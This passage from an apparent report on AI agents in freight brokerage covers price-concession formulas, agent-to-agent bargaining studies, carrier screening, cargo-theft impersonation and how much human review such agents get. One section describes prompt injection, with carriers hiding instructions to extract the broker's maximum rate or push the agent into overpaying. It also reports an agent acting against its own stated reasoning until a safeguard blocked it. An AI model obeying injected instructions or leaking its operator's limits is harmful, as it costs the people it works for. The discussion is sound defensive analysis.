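The anchor-and-resume rule prevents it by keeping two counters, one for the round and one for the agent's position on the concession curve. When the target changes, the agent:

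1. Works out how far its last offer has got across the new gap. Here that is $8.35 out of $135, or 6.2%.
2. Finds the position on the new curve that corresponds to that offer. The calculation is 10 × 0.062^0.4, which is about 3.29.
3. Rounds that position up to a whole number, 4.
4. Makes the offer for position 4, which is $1,800 + (4/10)^2.5 × $135, or $1,813.66.

In the next round the agent moves to position 5, and so on. If the new target is lower than the last offer, no position on the curve is suitable, so the agent repeats its last offer. For example, if the target dropped to $1,805, the offer would stay at $1,808.35.

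Under this rule, the agent never lowers its offer. The exact position, 3.29, would reproduce the last offer, and because the curve only rises, rounding up can't produce a lower one. Later rounds move further up the same curve. The agent caps its offers at the target, but it uses the curve only if the last offer was at or below the target, so the cap can't bring an offer below the last one either. The same reasoning applies to every later change because it depends only on the last offer and the new curve.

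| Round | Plain formula | Anchor-and-resume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,808.35 | $1,808.35 |
| 2 | $1,802.41 | $1,813.66 |
| 3 | $1,806.65 | $1,823.86 |
| 4 | $1,813.66 | $1,837.65 |
| 6 | $1,837.65 | $1,877.28 |
| 8 | $1,877.28 | $1,935.00 |
| 10 | $1,935.00 | $1,935.00 |

With this guarantee, a carrier that keeps refusing gets the higher price sooner. After the change, the agent is always two rounds ahead of the plain formula and reaches the full $1,935 in round 8. A cheaper way to avoid retractions would be to repeat $1,808.35 until the plain formula catches up in round 4. The agent's offer would not rise for two rounds, and some carriers might hang up, but the agent would concede more slowly on loads where the formula is meant to do so. The paper does not compare the two approaches.

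### Results against scripted carriers

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method in 115,125 simulated negotiations. The loads were synthetic, but their design drew on experience at a working brokerage. In the largest experiment, with 105,000 negotiations, they tested five bargaining strategies against five types of scripted carrier, and the target moved up or down once in each negotiation.

The carriers differ mainly in how they concede. The Cooperative carrier lowers its price steadily towards its cost. The Tit-for-Tat carrier matches the broker's concessions. The Deadline Exploiter hardly lowers its price until round 7, then drops it quickly. The Anchoring carrier opens very high, makes one large cut and then makes a small cut each round. The Hardliner barely moves, and leaves in round 8 unless the broker has covered 60% of the distance from floor to ceiling.

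The table below gives the averages. "Savings" is the share of the range between floor and ceiling that the broker kept, from 0 if it paid the ceiling to 1 if it paid the floor. It counts only negotiations that ended in a deal. The last column multiplies agreement by savings, which treats a failed negotiation as saving nothing, as if the broker then had to pay another carrier the ceiling.

| Strategy | Agreement | Savings | Retractions per negotiation | Agreement × savings |
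|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (*β* = 0.6) | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.074 | 0.477 |
| Equal steps (*β* = 1) | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.165 | 0.473 |
| Conceder (*β* = 2) | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.262 | 0.460 |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0 | 0.462 |
| Anchor-and-resume (*c* = 3) | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0 | 0.449 |

Anchor-and-resume never retracted an offer, as the proof showed it would not. It did less well on the commercial measures than the paper's summary suggests: it had the lowest agreement rate of the five strategies and ranked last in the final column.

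The paper nevertheless concludes that the method had the highest agreement rate of any strategy on loads with narrow spreads, at 68.4%. This can't be right, because the Conceder strategy must have reached about 72% on those loads. It led to agreement in 72.3% of all negotiations, and the paper reports that each fixed strategy performed almost identically at every spread. The equal-steps strategy also matched the method's figure, with an average of 68.4%.

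The claim for the method is better supported when spreads are wide. Its savings were 0.764, compared with 0.724 for Boulware, but it closed only 60.6% of those negotiations, compared with Boulware's 66.0%. Whether the higher savings justify the lower closing rate depends on how easily the broker can find another truck. They might three days before pickup, but they almost certainly don't two hours before, and the formula doesn't take the time of pickup into account.

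Some of the failures also result from the setup. Every synthetic load starts with its target exactly halfway between floor and ceiling, and the agent never raises its offer above the target. A Hardliner that wants the broker to cover 60% of the range will therefore leave every time, unless the target rises during the call. Anchor-and-resume reached agreement with 4.6% of Hardliners but with all of the Cooperative carriers and Deadline Exploiters. Its average agreement rate of 65.1% mostly reflects the equal mix of the five carrier types, so a broker whose callers were mostly cooperative would see a much higher rate.

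In 680 of its 21,000 negotiations, the method repeated its last offer after the target fell. Only 29.7% of those negotiations ended in a deal. Nearly all 680 had narrow spreads, where a small fall is enough to put the target below an offer already made.

The experiment does not measure how much retracting an offer hurts a broker. The authors assume that carriers see a retraction as bad faith, which is plausible, but they don't describe any scripted carrier walking away because of one. In a real market, a broker known for withdrawing offers might lose carriers for months. If so, the last column of the table makes the three fixed formulas look better than they are. The paper also doesn't test anchor-and-resume with a fixed *β*, although the two could work together, and a Boulware agent that never retracted might have beaten all five.

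### Results against a language model

The second experiment compared the formula with a language model that chose its own prices. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-OSS 20B, an openly available model with 20 billion parameters, of which about 3.6 billion are active at a time. They gave it the floor, target and ceiling but no calculator, told it to start low and concede gradually, and reminded it how many rounds were left.

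| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 225 | 2,250 |
| Agreement | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Savings | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Retractions per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The difference in agreement rates is not statistically significant, partly because the formula's rate is based on only 225 negotiations and has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The difference in savings is statistically significant but small. On a load with $270 between floor and ceiling, the difference of 0.048 is worth about $13.

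The two agents also had different permissions. The model could pay up to the ceiling if necessary, while the formula stopped at the target. The model's instructions also included a warning that losing a load costs more than paying slightly too much. These differences probably explain much of the model's success with difficult carriers. It closed deals with 32.9% of Hardliners and 60.9% of Anchoring carriers, compared with 4.4% and 24.4% for the formula. These expensive deals lower the model's average savings, because the average excludes failed negotiations. If failures are counted as zero savings, the two agents are almost equal, at 0.447 for the model and 0.444 for the formula.

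Lowering an offer two or three times in one call would be a serious fault in an employee, but the model's prompt deliberately left out any instruction against it, to test how an unconstrained model behaved. Such an instruction might have prevented many of the retractions, and a line of code that rejects any offer below the last one would have prevented all of them. The experiment shows that a formula that costs little to run can match a small, lightly instructed model at haggling over one number, but it provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

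The formula does offer consistency. Given the same floor and target in every round, it always makes the same series of offers, and the broker can change the language model without changing its prices. It also needs little computing power to run in thousands of conversations at once.

A third experiment replaced the scripted carriers with language models playing the same five characters. The agreement rate rose to 75.8%, and the formula's savings were about the same as before, at 0.707. Most of the improvement came from the toughest characters. The formula reached agreement with 52.9% of the language-model Hardliners, because the models sometimes ignored their instructions to walk away. The researchers take this as evidence that the formula works outside a script, but it may show only that language models are bad at playing stubborn carriers. No published test of this method has used real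 carriers.

### When the carrier has an agent too

Carriers can also buy software to bargain for them. Numeo advertises an agent that calls brokers about posted loads, confirms the details and negotiates the rate. A broker's agent may therefore negotiate with another agent, and both may use a language model to set the price.

The best evidence on how AI agents bargain comes from wholesale supply, not freight. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, using nine from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller whose goods cost $30 a unit bargained with a buyer who could resell them for $60. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Liang and Xu compared the results with the theoretical outcome for two perfectly rational negotiators.

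In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. Under the study's assumptions about the cost of waiting, the delay used up another 21% to 34% of the possible profit. The loss is probably smaller in freight calls, where an extra round between two agents takes seconds.

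A more serious concern is that some agents agree to contracts that lose them money. Every agent had instructions to reject such contracts, but the three weakest models still produced them in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the three strongest. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made a losing deal 36.2% of the time, and in most of the bad contracts the buyer had overestimated its revenue.

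A freight rate is easier to check than a contract that depends on uncertain demand, so brokers should see fewer of these mistakes, though they may still see some even with newer models. In one transcript in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over an item that had cost the seller $35 and was worth $41.40 to the buyer. The seller asked for $70, the buyer offered $32 and the seller came down to $55. One agent then took an action that contradicted its own explanation, and a safeguard blocked the trade. Both sides got nothing, although any price between $35 and $41.40 would have suited them both. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check on every deal that a weaker model makes. A broker's check only has to compare the rate with the ceiling, so there is little reason to leave it out for stronger models.

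The study also found that the division of the profit depends on which company supplies the model. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer received an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The order was the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't be the only cause.

A model's ability also affects its share of the profit. When GPT-5.2 was the seller and the weaker GPT-5-mini the buyer, the buyer got 35.2% of the profit. With the roles reversed, the buyer got 52.3%. In freight, the broker is the buyer. Suppose it would pay up to $2,000 for a truck and the carrier would accept as little as $1,700. If the same shares applied, the broker would pay about $1,894 if it had the weaker model and the carrier had the stronger one, and $1,843 if they swapped. The $51 difference is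 about a fifth of the $250 margin in the original example, but the shares come from a very different kind of contract and may not hold in freight.

The operator's instructions had the biggest influence on the outcome. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that their experimental design could explain. Buyers averaged 70.9% when they were patient and the seller was not, and 40.2% when the seller was patient and they were not. Both agents knew both settings, whereas a carrier normally has to guess how urgently the broker needs a truck, so a broker should probably make sure that its agent doesn't reveal this.

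A related weakness is that the formula raises its offer each round whatever the carrier does, so a carrier that has dealt with the agent before can learn to keep refusing until the offer reaches the target. Software that calls dozens of brokers a day would learn this quickly. The simulated supplier in *E-Commerce Bench* avoids the problem by responding to the other side's concessions instead of the round number, and it becomes firmer with an agent that concedes quickly. The Generous Tit-for-Tat strategy in the freight experiments also responds to concessions. It closed 26.1% of deals with Hardliners, more than any other formula, but only 6.5% with Anchoring carriers because it copied their tiny concessions.

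### Messages that try to manipulate the agent

A carrier's message can also contain instructions meant to change how the agent behaves. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because language models receive both their operator's instructions and other people's messages as text, and they sometimes follow instructions in those messages. A carrier might use it to find out the broker's maximum rate or to get the agent to agree to pay more than that.

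People outside freight already try to manipulate AI systems by inserting instructions into the text those systems read. The technique appeared in a contest between AI bargaining agents described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), and the organisers called for better defences against it. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that at least 1% of 200,000 résumés submitted to a hiring platform contained hidden instructions to the screening software. It is not publicly known how many carriers do the same, but they have at least as clear a reason to as job applicants, since a successful message earns them more on the next load.

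Keeping prices outside the language model limits the damage in two ways. First, the model can't reveal a number it has never received. The language model in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison had the ceiling in its instructions, along with an order to keep it secret, and a clever message might still have gotten the model to reveal it. In HappyRobot's demonstration, the model never receives the ceiling. The program that handles prices also enforces the one-time code, so a caller can't talk the agent into skipping the identity check. Second, the carrier's messages don't affect the formula, which calculates the next offer only from the floor, the target, the last offer and the round.

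The protection is incomplete because the formula still relies on the language model to read the carrier's offers correctly. If a carrier offers "nineteen and a quarter", the model has to turn that into $1,925. If it reports $1,725 instead, because of a mistake or a manipulative message, the formula may accept a price that the carrier never offered. *E-Commerce Bench* avoids relying on the model by using fixed code to read the offers too. That is easier in a written chat than on a noisy phone line, where an agent would do better to repeat the final price and wait for the carrier to confirm it.

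Price is also only part of the deal. Nguyen and colleagues' formula covers the basic rate for the trip. They leave pickup times, payment terms and charges for waiting at the dock to future work, although carriers bring these up all the time. If a carrier persuades the agent to promise an extra $100 for a delay in Philadelphia, the price in the formula will still be $1,850.

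## How do agents choose carriers and change routes?

A carrier that accepts $1,850 may still be unsuitable because its insurance has lapsed or its only free truck is a flatbed. The broker's software first excludes carriers that can't or shouldn't take the load. It then scores the rest, offers the load to the best one and confirms the booking. Excluding and scoring carriers don't require a language model. The AI agent is most useful for calling carriers, reading their replies and dealing with problems after booking.

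### Excluding carriers

Most carrier screening follows fixed rules. C.H. Robinson published its rules after the Supreme Court's ruling of May 2026. A carrier must have held active operating authority, the federal permission to haul other people's freight, for at least seven days. It must also have $1 million of liability insurance and $100,000 of cargo cover, and be registered with Highway, an outside company that verifies carriers' identities. C.H. Robinson also rejects carriers with a poor delivery record, too many cargo claims or a history of double brokering, which means secretly passing a load to another carrier. The rules it added after the ruling affected less than 1% of its yearly truckload volume in North America.

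A carrier's eligibility can change within days. C.H. Robinson (2026) says its systems monitor federal records in real time and automatically block any carrier that loses its operating authority or insurance.

Carriers are harder to filter by safety because about 94% of the more than two million active interstate carriers have no federal safety rating, according to Land Line's *C.H. Robinson tightens carrier standards after Supreme Court loss* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the rest are rated Conditional or Unsatisfactory. C.H. Robinson now rejects carriers with either rating, but this excludes only about 1.5% of all carriers. A broker that accepted only carriers rated Satisfactory would reject more than 95%.

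C.H. Robinson therefore adds its own analysis of federal safety data. The data is less reliable for small carriers because they have fewer inspections. If a one-truck firm had a violation in one of four inspections, its rate is 25%, and one more bad inspection raises it to 40%. For a large fleet with violations in 100 of 400 inspections, one more raises the rate only to 25.2%.

Strict filters also exclude some good carriers. In Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson 'trimming' carrier base after SCOTUS decision*, a truck owner shut out by the new rules argued that smaller brokers would gain because they can get to know carriers individually. He has an interest in saying so, but a broker with fewer eligible trucks will probably pay more for the ones it hires.

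### Scoring the rest

C.H. Robinson says it chooses carriers based on the customer's requirements, service expectations, timing and location, but it doesn't publish a formula. In the invented example below, three carriers have passed the filter for the Philadelphia load. Each gets a score out of 100 on four measures. The price score is 100 at $1,700 and falls by one point for every extra $5.

| Carrier | Asking price | Price score | Location | Past service | Safety |
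|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,700 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| B | $1,850 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| C | $1,950 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

The total is a weighted average. Location always counts for 10% and past service for 20%, and the broker divides the other 70% between price and safety.

| Weights | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 60%, safety 10% | 86 | 75 | 63 | A |
| Price 40%, safety 30% | 72 | 75 | 71 | B |
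| Price 20%, safety 50% | 58 | 75 | 79 | C |

Carrier A, the cheapest and least safe, wins whenever the weight on price is above about 44%. Whoever sets the weights is also putting a dollar value on safety, perhaps without realising it. With price at 40% and safety at 30%, each safety point is worth $3.75. A's safety score is 40 points below B's, which exactly cancels A's $150 price advantage, so B wins on location and service.

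A broker can set a minimum safety standard so that a low price can't make up for safety below that level. A minimum safety score of 50, for example, would exclude carrier A at any price. C.H. Robinson's rule against carriers it considers high-risk works this way. Such a minimum may also matter in court if a carrier the broker hired later causes a crash.

The agent also needs a rule for missing scores. If it treats a new carrier's missing service record as a zero, the carrier may never get a load and so never build a record. If it uses an average score instead, the new carrier may outrank one whose record is slightly below average.

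### Offering the load and confirming it

If the highest-scoring carrier declines a load, the agent can offer it to the next carrier on the list, a practice called waterfall tendering. With price weighted at 40% and safety at 30%, A ranks second after B, one point ahead of C. If B is busy, the load goes to A, the least safe of the three, even though the broker's weights put a reasonably safe carrier first. A manager testing a scoring system should therefore check the whole ranking, not only the top carrier.

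Carriers on the spot market also choose which loads to take. *Coordinating Spot and Contract Supply in Freight Marketplaces* (2026) argues that digital marketplaces often ignore this and so pay high spot prices for unpopular loads they should have given to contract carriers, while using contracts for loads that spot carriers would have wanted. Software can also recommend loads to carriers. C.H. Robinson says carriers book loads four times faster when its AI recommends them. This suggests the loads suit the carriers, but those carriers may not be the best ones for the shippers.

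Another problem arises when many agents choose at once. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which 50 AI agents acting for shippers chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. The agents used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent ranked three carriers, and the load went to the highest-ranked one with room for it.

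When all 50 agents used OpenAI's model, between 14 and 37 of them, depending on the run, ranked the same carrier first on the first day. The favourites filled up and raised their prices, and by the end of the month the average price paid had risen by about 80%. Splitting the agents among the three companies' models made no clear difference, because the models tended to prefer the same carrier. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the top three carriers' share of first choices from 46% to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains.

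New carriers got work in the simulation because the agents' preferred carriers had to turn loads away. But a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether the freight arrived, so the experiment can't show whether the agents chose well. Brokers' agents could cause the same crowding if they ranked carriers using similar models and data. However, a broker that has worked with a carrier for years has private information that the simulated agents lacked.

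Once a carrier agrees, the agent should repeat the price, trailer type and pickup time, and the software should check the carrier's authority and insurance again before sending the rate confirmation. Some brokers automate the whole sequence. DAT advertises that its Convoy Platform handles posting, bidding, matching and tracking, but says the broker sets the matching rules and stays involved in the decision.

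### Changing the plan during a trip

If the truck carrying the Philadelphia load breaks down in Indiana, an agent first has to detect the problem. GPS may show that the truck has stopped, but often somebody has to phone the driver to find out why. According to S&P Global (2025), C.H. Robinson feeds tracking updates from phone calls to another agent, which updates the company's platform and helps predict arrival times.

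The agent then has to estimate what the delay will cost. Suppose waiting for the repair costs nothing extra but carries a 60% chance of missing Saturday's delivery slot, while a second truck costs $700 and cuts that chance to 10%. If a missed slot costs $500, the expected cost is $300 for waiting and $750 for sending the second truck, so the agent should wait. If a missed slot costs $5,000, the expected costs are $3,000 and $1,200, so it should send the truck. The two options have the same expected cost when a missed slot costs $1,400.

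Even with accurate tracking, an agent can choose badly if it doesn't know what a missed delivery slot would cost the customer. A supermarket may accept packaged food a day late, while a factory waiting for a part may have to stop production. If the agent doesn't know the cost, or isn't authorized to choose the better option, it should refer the case to a person. Otherwise it can book a second truck and tell the receiver the new arrival time.

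Ocean freight has similar trade-offs on a larger scale. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of AI agents, agents order stock every week and choose one of two shipping routes. The Suez route costs 4 a unit and takes about three weeks, but a disruption can force the ship around the Cape of Good Hope. The Cape route costs 6 and takes about four weeks, but it is reliable. A diverted Suez shipment costs an extra 2, which brings it to the same 6, so an agent that compared only freight rates would always choose Suez. The only reason to choose the Cape is to avoid running out of stock while a diverted ship is late.

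Much of the older research is of limited help to an agent making these choices. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) finds that earlier models planned overall freight flows or set rules for whole hubs. They did not decide what to do with each shipment, as a broker's agent must.

### Missed pickups

C.H. Robinson's agents for missed less-than-truckload (LTL) pickups are a working example of this process. A pickup may be missed because the driver was stuck in traffic or the goods were not ready. One LTL truck may carry goods from up to 20 shippers, so a missed stop can delay other customers' freight.

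Employees used to check carriers' websites and make calls to find out what had happened to a shipment. If they couldn't find out, they tendered the shipment again and the carrier sent another truck, but often the goods still weren't ready or had already gone when it arrived. Now one agent calls the carrier, and another uses the answer to decide what to do next. The agents can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at the same time, according to C.H. Robinson (2026).

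The company says it has automated 95% of its checks on missed pickups and reduced unnecessary return trips by 42%. It also says this saves more than 350 hours of work a day on "hundreds" of shipments. If that means about 700 shipments, it saves about half an hour on each, which is plausible for a job that involved several websites and phone calls. The 95% refers only to checks, and the company doesn't say how many of the resulting decisions an employee reviews.

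Mistakes in these decisions are also fairly easy to recover from. If the agent wrongly sends a truck back, the carrier wastes a trip and the freight may arrive a day late. Diverting a container to another port is much harder to undo.

### Ocean, air and customs

C.H. Robinson's forwarding agents, introduced in October 2026, produce quotes and process booking requests, of which the company receives thousands a week. Its chief technology officer told Salivio that in about ten years of trying, the company had automated only about 5% of ocean and air booking requests using digital forms and data connections. This was difficult because the customer accepts the quote but its suppliers make the bookings, and one customer may have 50 suppliers. An agent can read each supplier's request without requiring them all to use the same form. The company says it still has more of the booking process to automate.

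The customs agents sort more than four dozen types of document, attach them to the right shipments, extract the important details and look for anything missing. This has cut processing time by 23%. Customs brokers still handle validation and compliance.

There is less evidence that the October agents change routes by themselves. They can suggest a port, a way to reach it (truck, rail or barge) and a place to combine shipments. The head of the forwarding business said that when plans change, "customers can evaluate a new routing" more quickly, which suggests that the agent supplies the options and the customer chooses. Indian Transport & Logistics put "global freight routing" in its headline, but the time saving it reported was in quoting.

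C.H. Robinson makes a stronger claim about its fourth-party logistics (4PL) business, which runs customers' entire supply chains. Its AI autonomously handles 92% of these shipments, including tendering, routing and exceptions (anything that goes wrong), according to Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson unveils world’s first AI tech* (2026). A companion tool studies the results and recommends changes, such as shipping once a week instead of on a varied schedule.

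The 92% is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how often the AI reroutes freight. Most shipments probably go roughly to plan. If 10% have a serious problem, the system could refer most of those to employees and still handle 92% by itself. A more useful figure would be the share of disrupted shipments for which the AI chose and booked a new route.

In a February 2026 announcement, Flexport also said its software automatically consolidates live freight into containers, within limits set by its experts. Consolidation changes how goods travel by putting several shipments in one container, but it normally happens before departure, so this doesn't show that the software can reroute a delayed shipment. According to The Loadstar, Flexport's AI customs auditor checks entries before the company files them.

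### When the carrier is an impostor

All these checks rely on the carrier being who it claims to be. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (April 2026) warned that thieves were impersonating legitimate brokers and carriers to steal freight. They typically use fake emails and websites to break into a company's accounts, then accept real loads in its name. Sometimes they also change the carrier's insurance information and its contact details in the federal register. They pass the load to a driver who may not know about the fraud, then change the destination and move the goods to another truck. The real carrier may learn of the fraud only when a broker calls about a missing load.

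A scoring system can make this worse by favoring a thief's low bid. Suppose a thief has taken over the identity of Carrier C, which has the best safety record in the earlier example. He doesn't intend to deliver the freight, so he can ask for $1,700 instead of $1,950. His total is then 93, 91 or 89 under the three sets of weights, which is the highest score each time. A safety minimum doesn't stop him, and neither does a seven-day waiting period, because the real carrier has held its authority for years. A one-time code helps only if it goes to a phone that the real carrier controls.

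An employee can make the same mistake, and the published theft figures don't separate loads booked by software from loads booked by people. Losses in the United States and Canada rose 60% to nearly $725 million in 2025, averaging $273,990 per theft, according to the FBI. Commercial Carrier Journal's *U.S. Cargo Theft Losses Hit $725M Amid AI Scams, DOT Report Warns* (2026) reports that the true total may be 10 to 15 times higher because companies fear that reporting a theft will raise their insurance costs. But physical theft, such as stealing a trailer from a parking lot, still accounted for more than two-thirds of cases, and better identity checks would do little to prevent it.

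FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026) says that CargoNet, which tracks cargo theft, recorded 547 incidents in the third quarter of 2026, down 33% from a year earlier. Fictitious pickups, in which someone poses as the legitimate carrier to collect the goods, rose from 18% of incidents to 25%, although their number fell slightly, from about 147 to 137. But thieves are choosing more valuable loads, and total losses for the first nine months rose 39% to $718.9 million.

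### How much fraud does automated screening catch?

Software can check every carrier more consistently than a busy employee can, monitor them all continuously and detect when supposedly separate companies share a phone number. C.H. Robinson says that in one year it blocked more than 450 "chameleon" carriers, firms that reopen under a new name to escape a bad record. It also says that it stops more than 1,000 theft attempts a month and that 99.999% of its freight is free from theft.

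These figures are some evidence that screening works, but they come from the company and are hard to interpret. If the 99.999% covers all 37 million shipments a year, about 370 still end in theft. The 1,000 monthly attempts would come to 3,000 a quarter at one broker, compared with the 547 incidents CargoNet recorded, so they must include much weaker signs of trouble than CargoNet counts. C.H. Robinson doesn't say how many of the blocked bookings came from honest carriers.

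Because thieves are rare, even accurate software can flag far more honest carriers than thieves. Suppose one booking in 10,000 is an attempted theft, and the software flags 99% of thieves and 1% of honest carriers. In 10,000 bookings, it would flag about 100 honest carriers and one thief. Automatically banning every flagged carrier would be unfair and expensive, so it makes more sense for the software to hold the booking while somebody checks.

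The FBI recommends verifying shipments and pickups through a separate channel before releasing the goods. If a carrier's contact details changed last week, for example, the broker could call the old number. An agent could make that call, but it would have to take the number from the broker's own records, not the carrier's email or the current federal register. At the warehouse, staff can photograph the driver, licence and truck and compare them with the booking before loading the trailer.

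## Which decisions take effect without a person's approval?

When screening software flags a carrier, the broker can hold the booking until an employee reviews it. Most bookings raise no flag, and firms differ on whether anyone sees those before they take effect. Approval can also depend on the type of decision within a firm. C.H. Robinson, for example, sends truckload quotes without approval, but its customs brokers still validate the paperwork that its AI agents process.

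### Four ways to involve a person

Suppose an agent finds a carrier that will take the Philadelphia load for $1,850. The broker could have set up the agent in any of four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens next | Can an employee stop the booking? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The agent suggests the carrier, and an employee makes the booking | Yes |
| Prior approval | The agent prepares the booking and sends it once an employee approves | Yes |
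| Limits and exceptions | The agent books any truck up to $1,900 and refers dearer ones | Only above $1,900 |
| Later review | The agent books the truck, and an employee checks a sample or the week's margins | No |

An employee who acts on a recommendation has to open the load and enter the carrier, and may notice while doing so that the trailer is wrong. Prior approval takes only one click. It also requires a rule for what happens when nobody responds. If the request expires, a person still decides whether to book the truck, but if the system books it after ten minutes without a response, the broker can only review the decision later.

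Loadsmart, a Chicago company that sells AI agents to shippers, separates "assistant mode" from "agent mode". In assistant mode, the software might suggest a rate or warn that a carrier is about to turn down a load, and an employee decides what to do. In agent mode, the customer gives an instruction once and the agent applies it to every matching load indefinitely. The customer has in effect approved thousands of decisions in advance, so the instruction deserves much more checking than any single booking.

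Firms often say that they keep a "human in the loop". This can mean that a person approves each decision in advance, handles only cases outside set limits, or reviews decisions afterwards. C.H. Robinson uses the phrase in two of these senses in one set of slides. For quotes, the account team gives feedback after the agent has emailed the price. For missed less-than-truckload (LTL) pickups, the phrase appears beside "Exception Management", meaning that people deal with the unusual cases.

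In the National Association of Manufacturers' *AI Supercharges Supply Chain Management at C.H. Robinson*, Megan Orth, a senior director at the company, says employees first teach an agent by giving it a lot of feedback. They then become less involved, although the agent still flags unusual cases for review. To find out how well a firm controls its agents, a shipper should therefore ask who could have stopped a wrong quote before it went out.

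### Where the firms stand

At C.H. Robinson, people review quotes after they have gone out. The account team's pricing strategy guides the pricing engine towards a price, whereas an authority limit would block certain prices from going out. The slides contain no maximum discount or minimum price at which the agent must stop. If the agent misreads a refrigerated load as a plain one, an engine with a 12% margin target will apply that margin to the wrong cost.

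The company handles emailed orders and delivery appointments in much the same way. Employees configure the software for each customer or location. The agent then enters the order in about 90 seconds, or picks an appointment time and requests it in about a minute. Previously, an order might have waited up to four hours for an employee to get to it. Because these agents pass work to each other, an early mistake, such as a wrong trailer type in the order, could reach the load board before any employee has seen it, unless an agent flags the case as unusual.

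C.H. Robinson goes further in its fourth-party logistics (4PL) business. Its *Lean AI supply chain orchestration* describes a platform that plans shipments, carries them out and resolves exceptions "without human intervention". The platform handles 92% of shipments autonomously, including some with order changes and routing disruptions. Jordan Kass, who runs this business, says in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *C.H. Robinson's AI Technology to Autonomously Handle 4PL Shipments* that the system will repair itself "without an alert or a human noticing a problem first". Without an alert, nobody can approve a repair before it happens, so any review has to come later.

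The chief executive, Bozeman (2026), sounds more cautious in *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*, where he writes that the technology is not "replacing human judgment" and that it gives employees recommendations. Both descriptions can be true, since people set the goals, build the rules and presumably deal with most of the other 8% of shipments. But his account fits the company as a whole better than it fits a typical 4PL shipment, which no employee handles, according to the company's figure.

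It is also unclear who approves changes to the rules. *C.H. Robinson launches AI system for supply chains* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Lean AI Engineer, the 4PL system's companion tool, recommends changes that can influence future decisions. Kass says it "adapts logic", which suggests some changes take effect automatically. The tool assesses an entire supply chain in 25 to 30 minutes, so it could propose several changes in a day. A bad change might affect every shipment on a route.

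Uber Freight also tells customers that its 30-plus agents "don't just suggest actions". Its voice agents make and answer calls to track shipments, reschedule them and "secure capacity", which means finding a truck and would normally involve agreeing a price with the carrier or driver. Uber Freight doesn't specify in its description of the agents which loads they may handle, how much they may offer or whether they can confirm a booking. It does say that its document agent triggers a manual review "when necessary". A shipper would need to ask about the voice agents' limits before assuming that they handle only cheap or simple loads.

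DHL's agents have less to do with money. DHL (2025) announced that its contract logistics division, DHL Supply Chain, was using HappyRobot's agents to schedule appointments, make follow-up calls to drivers, check transport status and coordinate urgent warehouse work. The agents handle calls and emails autonomously, which leaves employees more time for exceptions. The worst likely result of one bad call is a missed dock slot or a driver who waits for hours.

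Prior approval would make little sense for these calls, because a supervisor would have to listen to each one in full. DHL expects the calls to total millions of minutes a year. Listening to even two million minutes would take about 24 people, each listening six hours a day for 230 days a year, and those people could make the calls themselves.

In the headline of its September 2026 launch announcement, Loadsmart promises agents with "freight operators behind them" (Loadsmart, 2026). Damaged shipments and disputed charges can go to Loadsmart's own staff or back to the customer's team. Loadsmart operators who resolve these cases are spending the shipper's money, so the shipper should limit their authority as well as the agents'.

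Loadsmart also requires a person's approval for some agents' actions but not others. Its claims agent only drafts a response for somebody to approve. Its re-tendering agent, which finds a new carrier when the first one declines a load, books the replacement itself within limits.

The law firm Foley & Lardner describes broader uses in *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*. It says that AI agents autonomously manage about 40% of Flexport's forwarding operations and that Walmart's agents re-route shipments. The firm doesn't define "operations" or state the limits on either company's agents, so neither example appears in the table.

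| Firm | Decision | Known limit | Point of human review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.H. Robinson | Truckload and LTL quotes | Pricing strategy; price limit not disclosed | After the quote goes out | C.H. Robinson |
| C.H. Robinson | Entering emailed orders | Not disclosed | Setup beforehand; unusual cases | National Association of Manufacturers |
| C.H. Robinson | Next step after a missed LTL pickup | Not disclosed | Exceptions, not defined | C.H. Robinson |
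| C.H. Robinson | 4PL routing, tendering and exceptions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the 92% | C.H. Robinson |
| C.H. Robinson | Customs documents | Agents sort documents, extract data and look for gaps | Customs brokers handle validation and compliance | Salivio |
| Uber Freight | Calls to find trucks and reschedule | Not disclosed in its product description | Not disclosed for calls | Uber Freight |
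| DHL Supply Chain | Appointments, status calls and warehouse coordination | Not disclosed | Exceptions | DHL |
| Loadsmart | Replacing a carrier that declines | Rate ceiling; contracted carriers only | When no eligible carrier remains | Loadsmart |
| Loadsmart | Responding to claims | Agent may only draft | Before the response goes out | Loadsmart |

Only Loadsmart explains its limits in any detail. The others may have strict limits that they prefer not to publish. A broker has good reason to hide its maximum rate from carriers, but much less reason to hide whether it has one.

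### How to build the limits

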